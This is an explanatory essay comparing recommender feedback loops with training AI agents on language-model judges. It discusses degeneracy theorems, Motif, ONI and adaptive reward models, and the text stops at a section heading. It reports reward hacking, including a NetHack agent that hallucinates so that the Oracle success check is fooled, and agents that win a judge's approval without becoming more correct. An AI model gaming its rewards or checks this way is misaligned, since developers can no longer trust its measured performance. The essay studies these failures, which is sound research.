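# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender systems as a precedent for training agents on language-model judges

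## Two training loops: recommenders and agents scored by a language model

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show a user, such as products, songs, posts or videos, and learns from how the user responds. These responses, which include clicks, purchases and minutes watched, are called engagement, and engineers use them as the system's training signal. Since the recommender decides much of what users see, its training data partly reflect its own earlier choices. This is a feedback loop, meaning that a system's outputs shape the data, or the evaluator, from which it next learns. Such loops can narrow what a system offers. In the extreme case, which theorists call degenerate, the user's interests move without limit away from where they began.

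Reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error, now contains a loop that looks much the same. An agent acts, a language model scores the action, and training pushes the agent towards higher scores. In some systems the scorer also learns from the agent's output. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) drew the connection early, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They discussed old questions about recommenders alongside the tendency of reinforcement learning to exploit flawed rewards, and warned of complex feedback dynamics once developers tune popular models on their users' experience.

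### The recommender's loop

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulate the loop in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. The recommender scores every item by its estimated relevance to a given user at that time, then shows the user the few items with the highest scores. The user picks from this list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently from a mixture of popular items, old favourites and a few unfamiliar ones. After a series of these choices, the simulation retrains the recommender on the new record, which changes the scores and the next lists.

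The feed of the social network X is a current, large-scale example. X published the code of its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes a model, built on the language model Grok, that uses a user's history to predict how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, share it, linger on it, block its author and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top. X did not publish the weights, which reflect a decision by someone at X about what the feed is for. Outsiders can therefore learn that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not by how much.

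*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2025 literature review, describes a feedback loop in which a recommender retrains or evaluates itself on items it has already selected as relevant. If engineers add the resulting feedback to the training data, items the system passed over become even rarer in that data. If they add it to the test data, the test becomes biased towards the model being tested. The review distinguishes this from a loop in which users change their preferences in response to the system's suggestions. A recommender can be affected by either loop or both, and both need checking when a machine takes the user's place.

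### Agents, rewards and judges

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. An action is a keypress for a game-playing agent, and a reply or one word of a reply for a chatbot. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. Because γ is a number slightly below 1, distant rewards count for less.

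Training an agent requires a reward. Sometimes a short program can compute it by reading a game score or running a test on a piece of code. When no program can, developers use a judge, which is either a language model or a reward model trained on verdicts from a language model or from people. A reward model is a network that takes in an output or a situation and returns a number. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, crowdworkers compare pairs of texts, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and the language model then trains against that reward model. The reward model learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. If it gives two candidates the scores *a* and *b*, the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers the first at e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives a probability of about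 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

A frozen judge stays fixed while the agent trains, whereas developers update an adaptive judge on data the agent produces. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that standard practice treats the reward model as fixed, and proposes changing that. Much of the measured evidence about judges concerns frozen ones.

Any judge's score is a proxy for the quality that developers care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses *r\** for that quality, which developers cannot observe, and *r̃* for the reward they measure. Reward hacking happens when training shifts the agent towards outputs that raise *r̃* but lower *r\**. More loosely, it means raising *r̃* without raising *r\**.

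*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) is a well-documented case of training an agent on a language model's judgments. The agent plays NetHack, a text-based dungeon crawl with randomly generated levels, where most milestones take thousands of moves to reach. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues first gathered game messages ("The door opens.") from the play of an earlier agent. They had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compare the messages in pairs and pick the one that signalled more progress, then trained a reward model on its choices to serve as the judge. The reward model was frozen before the new agent began to train, so it was not updated on that agent's play. Agents trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself.

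One of the test tasks was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on Motif's reward together with the task's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time, while earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no progress. Yet these agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which makes the player's character hallucinate and see monsters in false shapes. If the agent then stood peacefully beside a monster for long enough, the monster might come to look like the Oracle, and the software that checks for success would record one.

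In this case the agent exploited a flaw in the environment's success check, a few lines of ordinary code, rather than the language model's verdicts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such episodes, notes that earlier algorithms had not found the trick in the same environment. Motif's reward kept the agent alive and exploring long enough to come across it. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce sensible play on their own produce cheating when combined. When they reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended.

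### ONI: a judge that learns while the agent plays

Motif needed a large and varied stock of messages before training could start. Its designers collected them by training another agent on the game score for a billion steps, so the method depended on a usable reward of the kind it was meant to replace. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement with a system called ONI, in which the messages come from the agent's own play and the language model labels them while the agent is still learning.

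ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack at once. It treats each message that appears on screen as a caption, which it can send to a language model (the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) on a separate machine for labeling. While the language model labels captions, a reward model learns from the labels and the agent learns from the reward model's output. The agent's total reward at each moment is the task's own reward plus the judge's reward multiplied by β, a constant the designers set. The judge's part is also divided by the cube of the number of times that caption has appeared in the current game, so that an agent cannot keep collecting much reward by triggering the same message.

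Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning labels into rewards.

ONI's simplest method is a lookup table. The language model labels a caption as helpful or not, and ONI stores the label. Whenever that caption appears again, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it was labeled helpful and 0 if it was not. Captions without a label also give a reward of 0.

The classifier is a small network trained on the same marks to predict whether a caption is helpful. It gives a reward of 1 when its estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Unlike the table, it can reward a caption that nobody has marked if it resembles captions that have been marked.

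The ranking version works like Motif. The language model compares two captions, and a reward model learns graded scores from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, so a rare treasure can in principle be worth more than two gold coins.

The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle one, where it still did well. The table was close behind, and the ranking version brought no clear gain, perhaps because the tasks cover only the opening of the game, where the same few messages recur.

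The game copies produce roughly 30,000 steps a second, far more than a language model can read. Over a run of 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the model labelled about 810,000 captions, often 0.04% or less of all observations. This share understates the model's coverage, because a label in the lookup table sets the reward every time its caption recurs. Zheng and colleagues found that labelling faster hardly changed the results. When they discarded 99% of the labels, performance collapsed with the lookup table but held up with the classifier.

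Because so much material is unlabelled, the order of labelling matters. The table and the classifier use a last-in, first-out queue, so the language model labels the newest captions first. The labels therefore track the agent's current behaviour, while captions from behaviour it has abandoned can stay in the queue indefinitely. Zheng and colleagues chose this rule for simplicity and suggest that one based on the reward model's uncertainty might do better.

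The ranking version instead draws its pairs at random from a list of captions. A side experiment shows that the resulting judge depends on how often the agent meets each caption. The agent learned when the list repeated each caption as many times as the agent had met it, but failed to learn when the designers removed duplicates, leaving about 70,000 distinct captions. They think very common captions, above all the blank one, had become too rare in the comparisons for the reward model to score them reliably.

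ONI's labelling model is frozen, and ONI does not query it again about a caption that already has a label. In the lookup version, a caption's basic reward can therefore change only once, from 0 to its label. The classifier's predictions can change as labels accumulate. Rewards can change more freely in the ranking version, because it rewards only observations that score above a running average of the agent's recent experience. As the agent improves, that average rises, and an event that once earned a reward may stop earning one. In all three versions, the agent influences which questions the language model gets, but not how the model answers them.

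A frozen labeller can still be wrong from the start. ONI prompts its language model to favour agents that maximise the game score. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) call that score easily gameable in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, because a player can stay on the first level and kill weak monsters indefinitely as they appear. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language-model agents on the score but, for much the same reason, also reports a separate measure of progress drawn from human games.

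### What has followed ONI

In NetHack, some of the same researchers have gone back to rewards written by hand. Pierluca D'Oro and Mikael Henaff, who both worked on Motif, co-wrote *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, and Henaff was also a lead author on ONI. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* uses no language-model judge. Its controller mixes five fixed rewards (for exploring new map, climbing back up a level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience) over 40 billion steps, twenty times the length of an ONI run. Matthews and colleagues treat generating rewards as an important but separate problem, so their use of fixed rewards is not evidence against ONI. However, this means that the group's largest recent effort does not test adaptive judges.

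Recent work applies the online loop to tasks with images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) trains simulated robots on tasks such as opening a drawer. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compares pairs of images, and a preference model trains on its answers. As the policy improves, it supplies new images to compare, and the cycle repeats. Unlike ONI, *CoRe* (2026) also rescores all the stored experience used to train the agent after each update of the reward model, so a change in the judge affects the rewards for past experience as well as new experience.

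Labels from a language model can also be useless. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) ran Motif as a baseline in a setting where the agent gets no fixed goal. The reward model was trained on episodes from a separate exploring agent, so the trained agent's play did not affect it. The reward model predicted held-out preferences correctly 50.2% of the time, about chance, and the agent learned nothing from its reward.

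### Where an adaptive judge gets its labels

Systems called "adaptive" differ in how much the agent can change the judge, and the source of the labels is the best indication of how much influence the agent has.

In ONI and its visual successors, a frozen model labels the agent's experience, and a smaller reward model learns from those labels online. The agent's behaviour determines which situations get labelled, but the labeller's standard does not drift. The labeller's errors persist, and the reward model can be badly wrong about situations that are rare in its training data.

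Other developers retrain the reward model on fresh human labels. They ask people to compare the agent's latest outputs, update the reward model and train the agent again. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that Wolf and colleagues analyzed this repeated procedure and found that it slowed the agent's overfitting to the reward model, but only under some ways of updating and of carrying data over, and each further round helped less. The labels provide new information about what people want, but developers have to pay people for them.

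The third possibility is a judge that is the agent itself or that trains jointly with it. In *RetroAgent* (2026), the agent reflects on its own attempts, scores their potential, and earns a bonus when that score beats the best earlier result on the same task. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) improves the agent and the reward model in turn without new human labels. As the agent changes, its outputs drift away from the examples the reward model was trained on, so a reward model that isn't updated gets worse at scoring them.

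Checking whether the task succeeded can limit what an agent and a judge come to agree on when they are trained together. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent and a language-model judge this way, with each run ending in an outcome of +1 or −1. The judge votes +1 or −1 on each step several times, and the reward for the step is the outcome plus the average vote. The judge's own reward for a vote is that sum multiplied by the vote. Since the average vote always lies between −1 and +1, the sum never takes the opposite sign to the outcome, and a vote against the outcome never earns the judge a positive reward. The outcome check is an anchor, a source of information about quality that the agent's outputs cannot influence, as long as the check cannot be fooled. The NetHack check could be fooled. The judge also learns only from differences in reward among its own votes on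 the same step, so if every vote on a step goes against the outcome, nothing corrects it. The agent can still learn from that step, because training compares the step's reward, which is then zero, with the rewards at the same point in other attempts at the task.

Wang, Xie and colleagues compare training with a frozen judge and training with an updated one. On household tasks in a text game, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time before training, 51.1% after training with the frozen judge and 55.6% with the updated one. The judge's accuracy on individual steps rose from 47.0% to 52.4%. On computer-use tasks the gain from updating was much smaller, with 49.6% success compared with 48.3% for the frozen judge. Both conditions include the outcome check, so the comparison supports updating a judge when there is such a check but doesn't test updating one without it.

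### The two loops side by side

| Recommender | Agent trained on a judge | ONI |
|---|---|---|
| User | Judge, or the people or model whose verdicts train it | Frozen language model that labels captions |
| Item shown | Output or action | Captioned moment that the agent reached |
| Click or watch time | Score or preference | "Helpful" mark, or choice between two captions |
| Ranking model: its prediction of engagement | Reward model | Lookup table, classifier or ranking version |
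| Ranking model: its choice of what to show | Policy | Policy that plays the game |

The ranking model appears in two rows because it serves as both a reward model and part of the policy. On X, it predicts reactions as a reward model would, and the system then acts on those predictions. In agent training, the reward model and the policy are usually separate networks, and developers can freeze one while the other learns.

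The two loops match least closely in the first row. A recommender is supposed to serve its user, so it may be right to follow when the user's taste changes. A judge stands in for someone else, so a drift in its standard reflects no change in anyone's wishes and is an error. Exposure can't change the standard of ONI's labeller, so that loop can degenerate only through self-selected data, whereas a loop with a jointly trained judge can degenerate in both ways. The agent loop is tighter in one respect. Every caption in ONI comes from the agent's own play, while the simulated users of Barlacchi and colleagues sometimes choose without the recommender's help, which adds some independent evidence to the data.

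The argument from precedent takes this table as its middle step:

1. Recommenders narrowed because they learned from data that their own choices had shaped.
2. Training an agent on a judge's scores has the same structure, most fully where the judge learns from the agent's outputs.
3. Certain remedies worked for recommenders: exploration (deliberately trying options that the model does not rate highest), counterfactual evaluation (estimating how a different policy would have done) and external audits by people whom the training loop does not control.
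4. Therefore developers who train agents on judges should use those remedies too.

The first premise is both historical and causal, so it fails if recommenders narrowed very little or narrowed for some other reason. How far the second premise holds depends on where the judge's labels come from. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the remedies worked because of the structure the two loops share, rather than because of something particular to human users, who keep their own tastes and can close the app.

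## How a recommender loop narrows: changing interests and self-selected data

A recommender's feedback loop can narrow because the user's interests change in response to what it shows, or because the recommender learns from data that its own recommendations shaped. On a live platform both can happen at once, which makes them hard to tell apart, but researchers can hold one fixed in a model. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interests change, while *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models users whose interests stay fixed.

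### What counts as degenerate

Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind represent a user's interest in item *a* at step *t* by a number, μₜ(*a*), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. An item can also be a category, such as cookery videos. At each step the recommender shows a few items, the user clicks on some, and the recommender's model and the user's interests may both change.

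The distance between the user's interests now and at the start is

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(*a*) − μ₀(*a*))² )

If interest in one item has risen by 3, interest in another has fallen by 4 and nothing else has changed, the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ is 5. The user's interests are *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance then eventually exceeds any bound, though it may shrink again afterwards. Interests are *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1, lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞, so that the distance eventually exceeds any bound and stays above it. Some measures of interest, such as the probability of a click, have a fixed range. Jiang and colleagues first map this range onto the whole number line, so moving without limit means getting arbitrarily close to an end of the original range.

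Jiang and colleagues distinguish between echo chambers and filter bubbles, terms that many writers use interchangeably. In an echo chamber, repeated exposure reinforces a user's interest, upwards or downwards, so the effect depends on the user. A filter bubble is the limited selection that the recommender shows, which depends on the system. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* makes the same distinction in a theoretical study of matrix factorisation, a common method that represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and predicts a user's interest in an item from how well their lists match.

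### Two theorems about a single item

To study the echo chamber alone, Jiang and colleagues suppose that the recommender shows one item for ever. Interest then follows

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + *f*(μₜ, ξₜ)

where ξₜ is fresh random noise at each step. Let *F*(μ, *x*) be the probability that the next change is at most *x* when interest stands at μ.

The first theorem gives a condition for weak degeneracy. Suppose that *F* is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and that there is a threshold μ° such that *F*(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ ≥ μ° and *F*(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ ≤ μ°. This means that interest at or above the threshold always has some chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has some chance of falling. Under these conditions, lim sup |μₜ| = ∞ with probability 1. The proof shows that a long enough run of outward steps would carry interest out of any range from −*B* to *B*. Such a run may be very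 unlikely, but its probability never drops below a fixed positive value, so one will eventually occur if the process continues forever.

Weak degeneracy alone is a poor sign of trouble, because even an interest that stays near zero almost all the time can meet the condition. For example, an interest might move one unit at a time, falling nine times in ten when it is well above zero and rising nine times in ten when it is well below. It would spend nearly all its time close to zero, but improbable runs of steps would eventually carry it past any given height, which makes it weakly degenerate.

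The second theorem adds two requirements and reaches strong degeneracy. No single change may exceed a fixed size *c*. There must also be an ε > 0 such that the average change is greater than ε once μ is high enough, and less than −ε once μ is low enough. Then μₜ goes to +∞ or to −∞ with probability 1. The second requirement, the drift condition, matters more. It means that each exposure strengthens a strong liking or deepens a strong dislike by at least a fixed amount on average. Interest keeps leaving the middle of the range, and each time it gets far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never coming back.

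Both theorems assume endless exposure. Where their other conditions hold, a recommender can prevent degeneracy only by showing each item a finite number of times. Otherwise, it can only change how quickly degeneracy occurs.

### A worked example

The simplest version has no noise, and interest changes in proportion to its current level plus a constant:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*

For *k* ≠ 0, the solution is μₜ = (μ₀ + *b*/*k*)(1 + *k*)^*t* − *b*/*k*. If interest starts at 1 and there is no constant drift (*b* = 0), this reduces to (1 + *k*)^*t*.

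| *k* | Effect of one exposure | Interest after 100 exposures | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Grows by 5% | About 131 | Grows without limit: degenerate |
| 0 | None | 1 | Stays at 1: not degenerate |
| −0.05 | Shrinks by 5% | About 0.006 | Settles at 0: not degenerate |
| −2 | Changes sign | 1 | Alternates between 1 and −1: not degenerate |
| −2.05 | Changes sign and grows by 5% | About 131, then about −138 | Swings ever wider: degenerate |

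Under the same rule, a user who starts at −1 with 5% growth ends at about −131, so a mild dislike becomes a strong one.

The row with 5% shrinkage shows how narrow the definition is. This user has lost almost all interest in the item, but the distance from the start never exceeds 1. The definition concerns only how far interests move, not whether the movement is good for anyone. A recommender that helped a user find a consuming passion could therefore be degenerate, but one that made its users lose interest in every item would not be.

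### How the recommender sets the pace

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a recommender that picks five items at a time from a pool of 100. The user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest in that item. A click changes μ by δ, and no click changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and μ starts between −1 and 1.

Under the rule just given, interest goes to infinity only for items with positive δ, although the researchers conclude from their second theorem that it does so for every item. The average change per showing is δ·tanh(μ/2), so if δ is negative, clicks lower the user's interest, missed clicks raise it, and it keeps returning towards zero. About half of the items have negative δ. The simulation results still stand, because the recommenders that pursue clicks soon show mostly items with positive δ.

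They compared five algorithms over 5,000 steps, averaging 30 runs, and measured speed as the distance divided by the number of steps. From fastest to slowest, these were:

- Optimal Oracle, which knows every item's δ and shows the five highest.
- Oracle, which knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest.
- Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one at random from each range and shows the items with the highest draws.
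- UCB (upper confidence bound), which shows untried items first and then ranks items by their click rate plus a bonus for those it has shown less often.
- Random, which picks five items by chance.

Under every algorithm except Random, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five most positively reinforced items. Much of the difference in speed between Random and the other algorithms comes from how often each item is shown. An item shown at all 5,000 steps can move the user's interest in it by up to 50, whereas Random shows each item about 250 times, which can move that interest by at most about 2.5.

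Better prediction speeds up the narrowing because a user who is very interested in an item is likely to click it, the click raises that interest further, and the item stays at the top of the recommendations. A less accurate recommender sometimes shows items the user is lukewarm about, and for those the effects of clicks and missed clicks on interest nearly cancel out.

Jiang and colleagues added random noise of up to ±10 to the Oracle's scores and ran it for 20,000 steps. A small amount of noise made degeneration faster than no noise did, and more noise slowed it only beyond that point. Without noise, the Oracle tends to keep recommending whatever the user happened to like at the start, even if interest in those items moves slowly. A little noise occasionally lets in other items, and those with a large δ rise until they hold the top places permanently. Heavy noise keeps breaking up any fixed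 selection. A little exploration can therefore do harm when interests move, because it helps the recommender find the items on which the user's interest moves fastest.

A larger pool of items slowed degeneration under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling but sped it up under both oracles, which had more extreme items to choose from. The delay was large for UCB because it must try every item once. With 10,000 items and five shown per step, that alone takes 2,000 steps.

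If the pool keeps growing fast enough, the recommender can limit how often it shows any one item. Five showings per step add up to 5*t* showings after *t* steps, so if the pool grows more slowly than *t*, the average number of showings per item rises without limit. Jiang and colleagues tried a fixed pool, one that grew with the square root of time and one that gained five items per step, each for 10,000 steps. Both oracles degenerated in all three. Thompson sampling levelled off only with five new items per step, while Random and UCB also levelled off with square-root growth. The levelling off with square-root growth probably reflects the length of the run, because the counting argument rules out a permanent halt at that rate and UCB's curve was still rising slightly.

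All these results depend on rules the researchers chose for how interests change. They acknowledge that interests are hidden, so testing the theory on real people requires a good proxy for them. They also treat items and users as independent of one another. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, object that this contradicts collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's taste from the behaviour of others.

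### Narrowing while tastes stay fixed

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, each of 100 users gets a fixed benefit, or utility, from each item. Users know roughly 98% of this utility in advance, while the recommender is given none of it. At each step, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item they have not had before. They choose the item with the highest known utility multiplied by *n*^−0.8, where *n* is the item's place in the recommended list. An item in tenth place must therefore have more than six times the known utility of the item in first place to be chosen over it. Preferences never change, so the distance defined by Jiang and colleagues is zero throughout, and nothing in this simulation can be degenerate by their definition.

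The loop can still narrow through algorithmic confounding, in which the data engineers use to train or test the recommender mix users' true preferences with the system's own past influence. A user who picks the first item on a list may love it or may just have seen it first. If the recommender treats every choice as a sign of taste, it moves similar items up the lists of that user and similar users. Their choices then seem to confirm the first inference.

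Chaney and colleagues compared four working methods with two yardsticks. The methods rank items by popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends chose, or by matrix factorisation. One yardstick recommends at random, and the other, called ideal, ranks items by each user's true utility. With single training, the recommender gathers data for 50 steps, trains once and then runs for another 50. With repeated training, it gathers data for 10 steps and then retrains at each of the next 90. (The paper also gives a run length of 1,000 intervals, but both schedules add up to 100.)

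The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how alike users become. It divides the number of items two users have both consumed by the number that at least one of them has consumed. Two users with ten items each, five of them in common, score 5/15, or one third. The researchers paired each user with the one whom the recommender treated as most similar, then subtracted the score that the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations. This accounts for the overlap expected between people with similar tastes.

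When the recommender was trained once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When it was trained repeatedly, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess grew with each cycle without a matching gain in utility. The effect extended beyond similar users to pairs chosen at random. Among these pairs, ranking by popularity raised the overlap most, followed by matrix factorisation and recommendations based on friends' choices. Recommendations based on attributes raised it least, but still above the ideal level.

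A second measure, the Gini coefficient, shows how unevenly consumption is spread across items. It is 0 if users consume all items equally often and approaches 1 if a few items account for all consumption. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items. A platform that tracked only one measure could miss a change in the other.

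Some users also lost more than others. Under every method, users who got less utility than they would have from the ideal recommender tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users have minority tastes, which a compact model of preferences captures badly. This explanation is consistent with the pattern but unproven, because the pattern is only a correlation across simulated users.

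Confounded test data favour systems similar to the one that helped produce them. MovieLens, a film-rating dataset widely used in research, comes from a site that recommends by collaborative filtering, so tests on it are likely to favour that method. Chaney and colleagues tried giving logged choices different weights as a possible remedy. In a preliminary run with repeated training, this both raised utility and reduced the excess similarity, but they report no figures. They also advise platforms to log information about the recommender alongside what users do, which would help to separate the recommender's influence from users' true preferences.

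The main result has held up in a second implementation. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description and ran each recommender 400 times instead of ten. The numbers differed somewhat, but repeated training again made users much more alike than single training did. They also surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that each study of filter bubbles used its own definition and measure, so agreement among such studies is weaker support than it looks. For example, they list both Jiang's paper and Chaney's under that topic, though Jiang's measures changes in interest and Chaney's measures overlap in consumption.

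Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) simulated an extreme case of self-selected data in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*. They started from real MovieLens ratings, then had simulated users watch every recommended film and rate it exactly as the system had predicted, so the users added no information. They measured diversity as the average distance between films described by 1,128 tags such as "futuristic" and "humorous". It fell from 6.75 before the loop began to 6.30 after ten rounds of 100 films each. They also looked for ratings that would let a single user escape the narrowing, including high marks for random films, and found none that raised diversity much.

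In a model by Xu and colleagues, a user who follows every recommendation is certain to end up confined to one group of items. The recommender chooses only from groups that appear in the user's last *m* items. If the user's recent history is action, action, comedy, comedy will disappear altogether unless the recommender offers it again before it drops off the list. Once all *m* items belong to one group, such a user can never leave it. If the user sometimes chooses independently, and each group then has some chance of selection, no state is permanent. The adoption rate in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues likewise controls how much evidence enters the record from outside the loop.

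### Recommenders built on language models

In *EchoTrace*, first circulated as "Echoes in the Loop", Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied recommenders that use language models, a case between ordinary recommenders and language-model judges. The language models in these systems invent extra user choices to fill gaps in the data, write profiles of users and items, or pick the items themselves. Park and colleagues tested one system of each kind. They divided the later part of a real record into five periods. For each period, they simulated every active user consuming as many recommended items as that user had actually consumed, added these items to the record, and retrained the system. As in Noordeh's simulation, no user's taste changes.

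When a language model picked films from MovieLens, users split into two groups, and the distance between the groups' average positions in the model's internal space grew from 3.73 to 9.29. Park and colleagues defined the groups in the last period and traced them backwards, which makes it more likely that the distance will appear to grow. But they found little or no systematic separation when they used the same procedure with LightGCN, a conventional recommender. The two groups also watched nearly the same mix of genres and received equally popular films, so neither taste nor popularity explains the split.

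The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention, the weight it puts on each part of its input. For 86–92% of users, the film in the viewing history that got the most attention was one the system had recommended in an earlier period. When half of the new entries were films users had actually chosen, this share fell to 45–65%, partly because the histories contained fewer recommended films. The change in recall, the share of users' real choices that the recommendations include, is easier to interpret. Over the five periods, recall fell by up to 6.19% when all the new entries were recommendations and rose by 23.74% with the half-and-half mixture.

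The language models also introduced errors that had no basis in users' behaviour. In every period, GPT-4o's user profiles gave the wrong occupation for more than 93% of MovieLens users, often calling them film critics, which is not an occupation in the dataset. An ordinary recommender loop amplifies patterns that began with users, but this one also circulated errors that began with the model. That makes it closer to training an agent on a language model's judgments.

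### Convergence, reward hacking and model collapse

Degeneracy differs from convergence, which happens when retraining no longer changes the model. An interest that shrinks by 5% with each exposure converges and is not degenerate. But one system can do both at once. In Jiang's simulation, the recommender settles on showing the same five items, while the user's interest in them keeps growing.

Reward hacking works equally well against a judge whose standard never changes, because the judge would accept some plausible wrong answers from the outset, and agents learn to produce them during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), agents trained on school mathematics problems with a language-model judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from about 0.72 to 0.94, but the answers did not become more correct. The experimenters had suppressed the agents'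 reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in a generative model that trains on the output of earlier models. It can happen without a reward or an evaluator. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) contrast it with what they call alignment collapse. There, an agent exploits a reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting data strengthens those errors. They regard model collapse as passive drift and alignment collapse as the result of optimisation against the evaluator.

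### Which judges can drift

Jiang's definition applies to a judge if μₜ(*a*) is the score that the judge gives to outputs of type *a*. A frozen judge's scores stay at their starting values whatever the agent does, so the distance in the definition is always zero and the judge cannot degenerate. The loop can then narrow only through the data that the agent selects. The agent learns from the outputs it tries, and as its policy concentrates on types that score well, it tries fewer of the others. ONI's reward model likewise gets data only from the situations that the agent reaches.

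Some developers freeze the judge for this reason. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge is a fixed copy of the agent from before training, so the standard stays constant while the agent changes. A frozen judge can also stay accurate on answers unlike those used to tune it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tuned a judge on the answers of four other models and then froze it. The experimenters checked all 25,600 answers in each run against a key that the judge never saw. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat during training, and the average reward never exceeded the agent's true accuracy. A frozen judge may do worse, though, on questions for which nobody can write an answer key.

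*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to describe a fixed judge that agrees less and less with people because the cases it receives have changed. This is not drift in Jiang's sense, because the judge's score for any given case does not change.

For an adaptive judge, much depends on where the labels come from. Suppose that a fixed and correct source supplies them, and that each update moves the score for a type of output a fraction η of the way towards its correct value *v*. Then

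μₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)μₜ + η*v*

This is the linear case with *k* = −η, and the score settles at *v*. Correct labels from outside therefore move the judge's score back toward *v*, which is the opposite of the drift condition. But they do this only for types of output that the agent produces.

Gauthier and colleagues show that training can still go wrong within that limit. Their toy agent picks points in a ten-dimensional space where true utility has a single peak. The adaptive judge is a small neural network, retrained on the agent's 50 most recent samples with labels from the true utility function. The agent first approached the peak and then moved away from it, even though every label was correct. This happened most readily when the network was too small to represent the true utility, and larger networks did substantially better. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score all outputs,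 so fitting it to one region can make its scores less accurate in another. The equation above omits this effect because it gives each type an independent score.

The drift condition could be met when the judge learns from its own verdicts, as it does in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. An adaptive reward model scores a group of the agent's responses to a prompt and compares each score with a baseline, its own estimate of the average score for that prompt. Training then raises the scores above the baseline and lowers those below it, much as in the second theorem. However, the baseline moves with the average score, and the push weakens as the gap widens, whereas the theorem requires a push of at least a fixed size. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the scores will drift without limit, but they still could, because its conditions are sufficient and not necessary, and shrinking pushes can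 add up without limit.

In the experiments, training on its own verdicts raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. But accuracy fell to 68.6% when the baseline was each group's plain average rather than a learned estimate. Another variant trained the model to widen the score gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, even when both were equally good. Accuracy then barely rose, to 76.1%, and the researchers think the model learned superficial differences between responses. They measured how well the model ranks answers but not how large its scores became, so the experiments don't show whether the scores would have diverged in a longer run. Agents that score their own attempts, and judges that train jointly with the agent without an outside check, could meet the drift condition in the same way.

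Fresh human labels may not escape the feedback loop, because the agent may influence people's standards even though a reward model's parameters do not. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn from human preferences while their output changes those preferences, and it names recommender echo chambers as the closest analogy. If the people who label an agent's outputs have spent months reading similar outputs, their interests can shift just as those of Jiang's users do, and their labels then no longer provide a fixed standard.

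## How much narrowing real recommenders produced

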